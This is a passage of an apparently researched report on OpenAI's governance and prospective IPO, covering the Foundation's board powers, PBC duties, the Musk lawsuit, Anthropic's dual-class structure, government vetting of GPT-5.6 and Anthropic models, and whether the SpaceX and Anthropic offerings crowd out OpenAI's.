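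Other shareholders can remove a director with two-thirds of shareholders' votes, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), a close reading of the company's charter by a former OpenAI employee and several advocates. These shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

Suppose every share has one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal. The motion would need 90% of the other votes if the Foundation held 26% of the shares, and 84% if it held 21%. Microsoft held roughly 27% in October 2025 and would have about 22% after the hypothetical IPO, so the motion would fail without Microsoft's support. Even if it passed, the Foundation would choose the replacement.

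OpenAI also needs the Foundation's written approval to issue most kinds of shares that can vote for directors. For example, it could not create a class of shares that let Altman elect the board unless the Foundation agreed. The Foundation can give up its Class N shares, but it must give the California attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or a material cut in its own rights.

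Microsoft's influence comes more from its contracts than from its votes. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft has access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including any models that an independent panel verifies as AGI. An IPO would not end that agreement.

### How independent the Foundation is

The power to appoint directors restrains the company only if the Foundation is willing to use it. When OpenAI reorganised, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The eighth, Zico Kolter, chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee and attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

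Not For Private Gain argued that if the shared directors put the business first, the Foundation's control would do little more than protect those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

OpenAI promised to reduce the overlap slightly, so that within a year at least two of the Foundation's directors would not serve on the company's board, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and is only an observer on the company's board. His appointment met Delaware's condition about a month before the deadline. If nobody else has joined or left, seven of the nine Foundation directors still serve on both boards.

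Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The nonprofit's board did use its power in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted, investors pushed for his return, and he was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board.

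An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety, so the episode does not really refute Weissman. But it does show that employees and investors can defeat OpenAI's board without casting a vote. They could do so again after a listing, when a falling share price would give both groups more reason to try.

The safety committee can demand changes to safety procedures and can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. But under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for the most serious risks, Altman or someone he designates first decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after an internal group assesses it and recommends safeguards. The committee has to notice a problem and step in, which is hard for part-time directors without their own staff. Its exact powers depend partly on a September 2024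 document that OpenAI had not published at the time of Not For Private Gain's analysis.

The Foundation also has a financial stake in OpenAI, worth about $190 billion at the March valuation, up from $130 billion in October 2025. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chairman, Taylor (2025), presented the link between OpenAI's value and the Foundation's wealth as an advantage, since the Foundation will use its shares to fund its charitable work. The Foundation will also receive extra shares if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. With the same number of shares as in October 2025, the company would then be worth over $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain worried that this reward could make the safety committee favour speed when caution would serve the public better.

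### What a public benefit corporation owes

Directors of a Delaware PBC must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated purpose. The law does not set the weight of each. A well-informed director with no conflict of interest meets this duty as long as some person of sound judgment would have made the same decision.

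Only shareholders can sue to enforce this balance. At a private PBC, they must hold at least 2% of the shares between them, a stake worth about $17 billion at OpenAI's March valuation. At a listed PBC, shares worth $2 million are enough. A listing would therefore increase the number of investors able to sue from a handful to thousands. They could sue over too much spending on safety as easily as too little. Shareholders have rarely brought such suits, so there is little evidence of how a court would apply the rule to an AI company.

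Since 2025, OpenAI's charter has required its directors to consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety and security. If OpenAI paused a dangerous model and its shares fell, the directors could say that the charter barred them from weighing the loss. This duty is stricter than that of Anthropic's directors, who have to balance shareholders' interests even in decisions about safety.

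OpenAI's rule does not explicitly cover other decisions in which profit and the mission could conflict, such as lobbying. OpenAI also agreed to publish its older Charter, a statement of principles. In the Charter, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project is close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. That promise is not in the certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain concluded that it does not legally bind the company.

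The attorneys general of Delaware and California can enforce OpenAI's commitments, a form of oversight that an ordinary PBC does not face. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Both attorneys general can act if the Foundation's directors neglect their duties, for example by letting the company release a dangerous model for commercial reasons. California can take disputes over its memorandum with OpenAI to court in San Francisco. OpenAI must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, although Delaware does not require PBCs to report to the public.

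OpenAI's legal protections are stronger than those of a typical public benefit corporation, but they depend on public officials who get much of their information from OpenAI. The California memorandum provides for regular meetings with OpenAI's directors and managers. It also states that the attorney general relied solely on OpenAI's information and assurances when agreeing not to object.

### The Musk verdict

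Musk asked a federal court to go much further than the attorneys general had, by removing Altman from OpenAI's leadership and undoing the conversion to a for-profit business. On May 18, 2026, the jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case, according to the Associated Press.

OpenAI won the case because the lawsuit missed the legal deadline. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises to early donors, whether its conversion was lawful and a proper use of charitable assets, or whether Altman should stay in charge.

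The attorneys general did not settle these questions either when they negotiated conditions and agreed not to object. The day after the reorganisation, Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff called this a "hastily arranged deal" that could not make unlawful conduct lawful, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). The California memorandum provides that it does not determine anyone's rights in other litigation.

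The verdict still mattered a great deal for an IPO, because before it, buyers would have risked owning shares in a company that a court might break up. The main remaining legal risk is that OpenAI breaks the commitments it made in October 2025. Those are recent, so OpenAI would find it hard to argue that an attorney general who sued over them had waited too long.

### Anthropic's share classes and trust

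Anthropic is also a PBC, and its S-1 shows how a lab can sell shares to the public while giving buyers almost no control. The table is based on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

| Class | Main holders | Claim on the company's value | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
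| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the board |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |

The trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, and the founders' votes normally decide the other three seats. If most of the founders cannot agree, their special share votes in the same proportions as Class A, and only then could public investors decide those seats. Selling more stock does not dilute the founders' 50.1%. They would keep it even if they gave away nearly all their other shares, and they have pledged to give away 80%. The special share disappears once the number of founders still at their company has been below three for 90 days.

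After that, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article carried by KSL. An outsider would then need more than one election to replace the board, which would slow a hostile takeover.

Anthropic designed the trust for five trustees with no financial interest in the company. In late October it had four: a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. They advise the company and choose directors, but the S-1 explicitly denies them authority over strategy and daily operations, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The law professor Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".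 He had also seen no explicit rule requiring the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model.

The trust has not always used its right to elect a majority of the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the blogger loops (2026), points out that in early October one of the trust's four board seats had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break most ties. Mowshowitz also concluded from the S-1 that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them.

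The OpenAI Foundation has stronger powers than Anthropic's trust but is less independent. The Foundation appoints every OpenAI director and can block a release, while the trust chooses four Anthropic directors and can only advise. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, whereas the Foundation is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, and most of its directors also run the company they are supposed to supervise.

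OpenAI's agreement with California also sets stricter rules for board committees than Anthropic follows. OpenAI promised that only independent directors would sit on its nominating, pay and audit committees, though its own board decides who counts as independent. Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and used the resulting exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee.

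Investors bought Anthropic's shares even though the company warned in its S-1 that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. The shares sold for $83 and closed at $97.17 on the first day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Such terms are common among technology companies. In 2025, 15 of the 31 that went public in the US had more than one class of shares, according to figures Lichtenberg cites. OpenAI could probably keep the Foundation's powers and still find buyers, so fear of losing formal control is a poor reason to postpone an IPO.

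### Would a listing make OpenAI safer?

In her April interview, Friar described going public as a "credentializing moment", when "people are checking your balance sheet, the SEC is governing you". She was talking about credibility, not AI safety, but audited accounts, published risks and the threat of lawsuits could also make a lab more honest about safety. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law expert, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company like OpenAI is governed because it does not have to publish much.

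Anthropic's filing supports this argument. When the blogger loops described the company's structure on October 7, Anthropic had not yet published the founders' planned voting rights, so loops could only cite press reports. Less than three weeks later, anyone could read in the S-1 how many votes the founders would get and when they would lose them. The filing also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

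Liability could make safety claims more reliable too. Suppose a listed lab writes that it tests every model for the ability to help make biological weapons, but it skips one. If the truth comes out and the shares fall, people who bought them in the meantime can sue. This gives the lab's lawyers a strong reason to check such claims before the lab publishes them.

But securities law protects investors, not the public. A false claim that never affects the share price will rarely lead to a successful lawsuit, however dangerous the model. A lab can also reduce its legal risk by making vaguer promises. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's S-1 mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. He thinks Anthropic wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible. If he is right, the listing led Anthropic to disclose more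 about its finances and ownership but to be less candid about its technology.

Altman has argued that OpenAI can more easily put safety first as a private company. Anthropic's leaders seem to have had a similar worry about outside investors. In August, two people familiar with the matter told The Information that the founders' extra votes were meant as partial protection against shareholder pressure (*Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*).

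But extra votes do not protect a company from the effects of a falling share price. If a pause cut OpenAI's value from $1 trillion to $800 billion, the company would have to sell a 7% stake instead of 5.7% to raise $60 billion. Employees' shares would also lose a fifth of their value, and some employees might leave for a competitor that had not paused. Aprill said "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits," and thought the Foundation's directors might be tempted too, since so many of them also sit on the company's board.

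Much of this pressure exists without a listing, as the revolt of 2023 showed. Labs also face pressure from competitors. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic wrote in its S-1 that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at recursive self-improvement. He concluded that Anthropic would not slow down alone. A private lab facing the same competition would have the same reason not to slow down.

Nobody yet knows how a listed lab will behave when safety becomes very expensive. In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026), a podcast recorded before Anthropic's shares began trading, Frazier and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School discussed what would make a safety commitment last when it conflicts sharply with profit. Whether OpenAI's commitment would last probably depends more on the Foundation than on the stock market. More directors who serve only the Foundation,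 and a safety committee with its own full-time staff, would make a costly pause more likely whether or not OpenAI goes public.

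## Government vetting of GPT-5.6 and what it means for investors

The US government, like the OpenAI Foundation, can hold back OpenAI's models. About two weeks after OpenAI announced its draft S-1, the Trump administration asked the company to limit the release of GPT-5.6, its next flagship model. OpenAI agreed to release the model to a small group first and to everyone else later.

### From the first hint to general release

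By June 10, Pachocki had told staff that a model code-named 5.6 would be a "meaningful improvement" on GPT-5.5. Bhowmik (2026), in *OpenAI IPO*, attributes this to The Information, which expected the model to be released that month.

On June 24, Altman told staff that GPT-5.6 would go to a few partners first, at the federal government's request. One person familiar with the matter told The Information that Altman thought a limited release was the best way to get the model to everyone quickly. The request came from the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes it as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

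The preview began on June 26 with about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). They could use the model in Codex or build it into their own software, but it was not available in ChatGPT, according to an OpenAI help page. More than 50 million paying ChatGPT users therefore had to wait.

Accounts differ on how much say officials had over the list of companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access one customer at a time, according to Quartz (2026). Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that OpenAI sent names and the government gave feedback, but also that customers needed clearance. The word "shared" understates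 the officials' role if they could remove companies from the list.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on July 9, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). The preview had lasted 13 days, but the request may have delayed the release by less than that. Human testers still had two weeks of work left when the preview began, according to Roytburg and Nolan. OpenAI also gave its own reason for a phased release, saying that tests cannot cover every way people might use a model.

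Officials were worried about hacking. In OpenAI's tests, Sol, the most powerful version of GPT-5.6, found bugs in two web browsers but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. It therefore stayed below the critical level of cyber capability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI accepted the limits as a short-term step but objected to making them the "long-term default".

### Four kinds of government power

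The government used three methods to influence AI releases that summer, and only the export-control order was legally binding. The table also lists a licence, which the government says it does not require.

| Method | Does it bind the company? | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary framework | No. Developers can choose to take part in a standing procedure. | The executive order of June 2 |
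| Request | No. Officials ask for something in a particular case. | GPT-5.6 |
| Export-control order | Yes. It bars foreigners from getting a product. | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Licence | Yes. The company cannot release a product until the government approves it. | None for AI models |

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an order by President Trump, set up the framework. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test to decide which models have strong enough cyber skills to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom they can choose together with officials. According to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026), a draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, which some people in the industry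 wanted to cut to 14.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. If the government took the full 30 days and the preview then lasted 13 days, like GPT-5.6's, the public would get the model 43 days after the government did. The developer could use some of that time for its own tests, so the process would not necessarily delay the release by 43 days.

None of this was in place when OpenAI launched its preview. The order gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to design the framework. Before then, OpenAI had received only a request, which it could legally have refused.

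Anthropic had no such choice when the Commerce Department ordered it on June 12 to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest models. Fortune (2026) reported that night that the order covered foreigners living in the US, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic turned both models off for every customer to be sure of complying. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of US export controls of this kind.

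The government was concerned about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. According to MLex, Anthropic later said that researchers at Amazon, a large investor in both Anthropic and OpenAI, had found it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that the method had exposed only minor, known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It added that almost no new model could be released if the government applied the same standard to everyone.

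Anthropic had also worked with the US government for weeks before the launch to test Fable 5's safeguards. Investors therefore cannot assume that a model is safe from government action because officials helped test it. Anthropic could start restoring Fable 5 on July 1, after 19 days, but at first it could offer Mythos 5 only to US organisations.

The legal basis for the order is uncertain. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, Commerce had withdrawn the rule that would have put model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on the export-control list. Commerce apparently relied instead on the idea that giving a foreigner access to controlled technology counts as an export, even inside the US. The essay questions whether that idea applies to an AI model's answers, which do not exist until somebody asks for them.

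### Is this licensing in practice?

In October, the law and national security website Lawfare argued in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that the government now licenses AI models in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, also calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Fortune much the same about the events of June.

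By contrast, the White House order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, another legal website, argues that the president could not have created such a requirement by executive order without authority from an existing or new law. OpenAI also called its rollout voluntary.

The critics have the better argument about the most capable models, because the government's request was hard for OpenAI to turn down. OpenAI could legally have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, but it had just seen the government take a competitor's best models off the market in one evening. It described the limited preview as the "strongest path to broader availability", which suggests that it expected a refusal to delay the wider release even longer.

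For investors, this informal system may be worse than formal licensing. A licensing law would normally set criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal, so companies could plan their releases. Critics told Roytburg and Nolan that the informal system had no published criteria and no appeal process. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a commentary on the June order, called the result the worst version of licensing because the government had acted arbitrarily and after the model was already in use.

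A company could sue, and Just Security expects judges to block any permit requirement without a basis in law. But a 30-day delay would probably end before a court ruled. Suing could also damage the company's relations with the officials who will review its next model.

### When a fact is material

Whether a company has to tell investors about this kind of vetting depends largely on whether the vetting is "material". The US Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Court added that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on how likely the event is and how large its effect would be.

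A company does not have to publish every material fact immediately, but its S-1 must describe the material risks of buying the shares and cannot leave out a fact if the omission makes the rest misleading. Courts have held that a company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. If vetting is material for OpenAI, it would be unwise to write only that the government "may" ask it to delay a model, since the government has already asked it to limit one.

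OpenAI submitted its first draft by June 8, before the order against Anthropic and probably before the request about GPT-5.6. That draft could have discussed the executive order but not what followed. Comparing it with the public S-1 should show how OpenAI's description of the risk changed.

The NSA's test is classified, so OpenAI might be unable to tell investors how close its next model is to the threshold, even after it publishes its S-1.

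### What a 30-day delay could cost

A rough estimate of the lost revenue needs four assumptions:

- OpenAI takes in $10 billion a quarter, as it did in the third quarter of 2026, or about $109 million a day.
- Customers keep paying for the older models during the delay, so OpenAI loses only the extra revenue from the new one.
- The new model would raise total revenue by 10% from the day of its release.
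- No customers leave, and later models arrive on time.

The loss is then:

$109 million × 30 days × 10% = $327 million

The 10% is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Extra revenue from the new model | Revenue lost in 30 days | Share of the $35 billion expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $164 million | 0.5% |
| 10% | $327 million | 0.9% |
| 20% | $654 million | 1.9% |

On the same assumptions, the 13-day preview of GPT-5.6 cost OpenAI at most about $142 million. The real cost was probably lower, because OpenAI's revenue had not yet reached the third-quarter average and testing took up some of the 13 days.

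The effect on profit would be smaller still. Serving customers cost OpenAI 57 cents per dollar of revenue in 2025, and at that rate losing $327 million in sales would also save it about $186 million. New flagship models can be even less profitable at first. According to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), AI labs typically subsidise their most powerful models early on, and Anthropic had planned to give paying subscribers Fable 5 for only two weeks before charging extra. A new model can also reduce what some customers pay. Terra, the middle version of GPT-5.6, costs half as much as GPT-5.5 for similar performance.

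Losing customers would cost more. If companies that provide 2% of OpenAI's revenue switched to a competitor during the delay and stayed there for a year, OpenAI would lose about $800 million. If every new model came out 30 days late, OpenAI's revenue growth might fall a month behind schedule. At the growth rate OpenAI forecasts, revenue in 2027 would then be about $96 billion instead of $105 billion.

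A single 30-day delay is therefore small for a company of OpenAI's size, and might not be material by itself. A rare but severe order could matter much more. Suppose investors see a 2% chance that the government will block OpenAI's best models for long enough to cut the company's $852 billion value by a quarter. The expected loss is:

0.02 × 0.25 × $852 billion = $4.3 billion

FutureSearch found a similar pattern when it forecast the effects of the June order on Anthropic. Its median date for Anthropic's IPO stayed near mid-December 2026, but the late end of its range moved from May 2027 to April 2028. It raised its forecast for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, which ran mainly on models that the order did not affect. Anthropic went public in November, slightly earlier than the median forecast.

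### How Anthropic described the risk

In its prospectus, Anthropic told investors about specific government actions as well as general dangers. Reuters saw the document before it was public, and Business Standard published the Reuters report as *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic warned that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" as a result.

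The prospectus also covered the Commerce Department's order. Anthropic said it had turned off both models and later restored them, and warned that the government could take similar action again. This wording makes clear that such action has already happened.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, describes how the harm could spread beyond government contracts. Customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection, and Anthropic's reputation could suffer even if it won its case against the Pentagon. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, quotes Anthropic's further warning that its views on AI safety could lead to "disproportionate regulatory action".

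Some of this risk is specific to Anthropic. Transformer found it hard to tell whether the June order was about safety or about hurting a company the administration disliked. But officials then asked OpenAI, which had no comparable feud with them, to hold back GPT-5.6. This suggests that security was at least part of the reason, and that good relations with the administration do not exempt a company from vetting.

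Investors had known about the risk of government intervention since June, when the technology analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that anyone betting on these companies should have expected it. The risk did not stop them from buying Anthropic's shares.

### Did vetting delay OpenAI's IPO?

No known source shows that vetting affected the timing of OpenAI's IPO. Although the two overlapped, vetting probably did not affect the timing at first, because OpenAI wrote that a listing might be "a while" away, and did so four days before the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic. Bhowmik's account of Altman's Slack message does not list government vetting among the things that could change the date.

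Altman came closest to linking the vetting to the IPO in September, when he spoke about working with governments as a private company. By then GPT-5.6 had been generally available for two months, and his published remarks did not mention it. Anthropic's experience also suggests that vetting alone would not stop a listing. The government treated Anthropic more harshly than OpenAI, yet Anthropic went public less than five months after it began restoring its models.

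Vetting could still complicate a listing in 2027. If officials asked OpenAI to hold back an important model during the roadshow, OpenAI would have to decide whether the request was material and, if so, tell investors before they bought the shares. The disclosure could force it to lower the price or postpone the sale. OpenAI could reduce this risk by listing shortly after a major release, though it might still have to withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

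## Whether OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX compete for the same money

SpaceX and Anthropic sold about $179 billion of shares to the public between June and November 2026, in the two largest IPOs on record. OpenAI will be the last of the three to list. By then, investors may have spent much of the money they were willing to put into AI companies, which could lower the price OpenAI gets for its shares.

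### Crowding out and two other explanations

Crowding out means that one giant offering lowers the price of the next one, or the demand for it. In the strongest version, investors have a fixed pool of money, so each dollar Anthropic raises leaves one less for OpenAI. In a milder version, investors can find more money, but they have to sell other investments or put more of their savings into one industry, and they want a lower price in return.

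Early listings could also affect OpenAI by informing investors. Anthropic's S-1 and share price gave investors their first public measure of what a leading AI lab earns, spends and is worth. If investors respond mainly to this information, OpenAI's price should rise on good news about Anthropic and fall on bad news.

Investors may instead judge each company separately. OpenAI's price would then depend on its own revenue, losses and prospects, and Anthropic's IPO would have little effect on it.

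| Explanation | Effect on OpenAI if Anthropic's shares do well | Effect on OpenAI if they do badly | What matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowding out | A lower price than if Anthropic had not listed | Also a lower price | How much money the earlier offerings took, and how recently |
| Information | A higher price | A lower price | What investors learn about AI labs |
| Individual merit | Little | Little | OpenAI's own results |

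All three causes could operate at once, and a low price for OpenAI would not by itself show which one was responsible. If Anthropic's shares had collapsed, for example, both crowding out and information from that collapse would lead to a low price for OpenAI. A case where Anthropic does well while OpenAI struggles to raise money is more revealing, because good news about Anthropic cannot explain OpenAI's difficulty, while crowding out and doubts about OpenAI both can.

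### SpaceX: $85.7 billion in June

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, also owns the AI developer xAI. It floated a $2 trillion valuation before settling on a lower target, according to PitchBook's *OpenAI Joins the Mega-AI Lab IPO Race, but Timing Is Uncertain*. In June it raised $75 billion at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. It lost $4.94 billion on revenue of $18.67 billion in 2025, Quartz (2026) reported from the company's filing.

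The total later rose to $85.7 billion because the underwriters used an over-allotment option, which usually lets them buy up to 15% more shares at the IPO price. They tend to use it when the shares trade above that price.

SpaceX was worth $2.1 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and more than $2.5 trillion within a week. By the time Anthropic listed in November, SpaceX's value had fallen to about $1.95 trillion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* (2026). Investors who bought in SpaceX's IPO were still about 10% ahead, but those who bought at $2.5 trillion had lost more than a fifth of their money. SpaceX's shares had already dropped quickly in June, months before Anthropic's IPO, which can therefore explain at most part of the fall.

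### Anthropic: $93.5 billion in November

At its IPO price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion. News outlets reported different totals for the money raised, depending on what they counted.

| What the total includes | Amount |
|---|---|
| The 980 million shares priced on November 18 | $81.3 billion |
| Those shares and a private sale to seven companies | $107.3 billion |
| The IPO after the banks took 147 million extra shares | $93.5 billion |
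| The full IPO and the private sale | $119.5 billion |

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, an industry newsletter, explains that the Financial Times's figure of more than $100 billion includes the private sale. NPR's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026) gave a similar figure but described it all as IPO money. Anthropic (2026) published the final totals on November 20. The company received about $117.6 billion before fees, and existing holders received the other $2 billion or so.

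The private sale brought in $26 billion from AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and a subsidiary of the chipmaker TSMC. They paid $83 a share, the same price as the public, but their shares have almost no voting rights. All seven sell chips or computing power, so they have reasons beyond those of ordinary shareholders to invest in a large AI lab.

Anthropic's shares first traded at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. This was still a gain of 17%, on a day when the Nasdaq and the S&P 500 both fell more than 2%. Gulf News valued the company at $1.75 trillion that evening, well above the figure in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026). Both reports gave the same share price, but the higher valuation includes shares promised to employees who do not yet own them.

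Anthropic's shares soon lost their first-day gain. They fell to a low of $81.91 on November 24, below the IPO price, then rose for six sessions in a row to $121.04 on December 3. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) put the company's value that day at $1.58 trillion, again using the smaller share count. With the promised shares included, the value was about $2.2 trillion.

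Anthropic offered investors much faster growth than SpaceX. Its revenue rose to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to its filing of November 2. Quarter-over-quarter growth slowed to about 47%, from about 144% in the second quarter. It made an operating loss of $567 million after an operating profit in the second quarter, and mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly from an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares.

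Anthropic reported revenue of $33.24 billion and a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). Most of that loss was an accounting charge.

### The cash raised and the value of the companies

When OpenAI announced its filing, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Joins a Massive AI IPO Pipeline Now Worth $3.6 Trillion* (2026) added together the values of all three companies. The IPOs require much less than $3.6 trillion from investors because each company sells only a small part of itself. SpaceX sold about 5% and Anthropic about 6%. If OpenAI raised $60 billion, the three IPOs would total about $239 billion, less than 2% of the combined value of Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia in November.

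A company's market value can also rise by more than investors put in. Anthropic's value rose by about $250 billion on its first day of trading, but the company received none of it. Investors traded a small number of shares at a higher price, and market value is calculated by applying that price to every share. With so few shares available, modest changes in demand can move the price a long way in either direction.

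When investors trade shares after an IPO, the money stays among them. If a pension fund buys $1 billion of Anthropic shares from a hedge fund, the hedge fund has $1 billion that it could put into OpenAI. Anthropic, however, will spend the $117.6 billion it raised on computing and other costs. The chipmakers and cloud companies it pays could choose to invest some of that money in OpenAI.

### Index funds

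An index fund holds the stocks in an index in set proportions, so it has to buy shares of any company that joins the index, whatever their price. This demand does not depend on anyone's opinion of the company.

Nasdaq changed the rules for its Nasdaq-100 index six weeks before SpaceX listed. According to Nasdaq (2026), it consulted investors in February, announced the changes on March 30 and put them into effect on May 1. A newly listed company can now join after 15 trading days if it would rank among the 40 largest in the index, instead of waiting at least three months. Nasdaq also dropped a rule that at least 10% of a company's shares had to be free to trade. The shares that SpaceX and Anthropic sold in their IPOs would not alone have met that minimum.

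SpaceX reportedly made early entry to the index a condition of choosing Nasdaq over the New York Stock Exchange, according to Parekh. Most professional investors who responded to Nasdaq's consultation supported the faster entry. Several individuals objected that it could put index funds' money into unproven or overvalued companies, according to Nasdaq's summary of the responses.

Nasdaq limits the effect by capping how much a company with few tradable shares can count for in the index:

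value used for the index = the smaller of (value of all listed shares) and (3 × value of tradable shares)

Nasdaq gives the example of a $1 trillion company with $60 billion of tradable shares. The index would treat it as a $180 billion company, which would have given it a weight of about 1% in March 2026. If funds with $600 billion of assets track the index, they would have to buy about $6 billion of the company's stock, or 10% of the tradable shares.

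Anthropic will join the Nasdaq-100 on December 21. Estimates of how much stock the funds that track the index will have to buy range from about $6 billion, in Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026), to more than $12 billion, which Parekh attributes to JPMorgan. At the December 3 price, this would be 4% to 9% of the shares Anthropic sold in its IPO. Two other index providers, MSCI and FTSE Russell, also planned to add the company within weeks of its listing.

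This buying doesn't guarantee a higher price. SpaceX's shares fell nearly 7% on the day it joined the Nasdaq-100 in July (The Queenslander, *Anthropic nabs Nasdaq 100 spot after wild post-IPO ride*, 2026). Nasdaq announces additions in advance, so other traders can buy early and sell to the funds.

S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) announced in June that the much larger S&P 500 would make no exception for giant companies, and rejected a proposal to cut the waiting period from 12 months to six. It also kept the requirement that a company make a net profit over the past year and in its most recent quarter (Fortune, 2026). Nasdaq and FTSE Russell, by contrast, now allow faster entry (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). Funds with about $7.5 trillion follow the S&P 500, and Bloomberg Intelligence had estimated that quick entry for SpaceX would have forced them to buy about $14 billion of its shares. OpenAI lost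 $38.5 billion in 2025, so these funds are unlikely to buy its shares soon after it lists.

Funds that track the Nasdaq-100 counteract crowding out, because they usually raise the cash to buy a newly added company by selling a little of everything else they hold. If OpenAI lists on Nasdaq and qualifies for early entry, these funds will sell some of their SpaceX and Anthropic shares to buy OpenAI's.

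### Individual investors and the end of lock-ups

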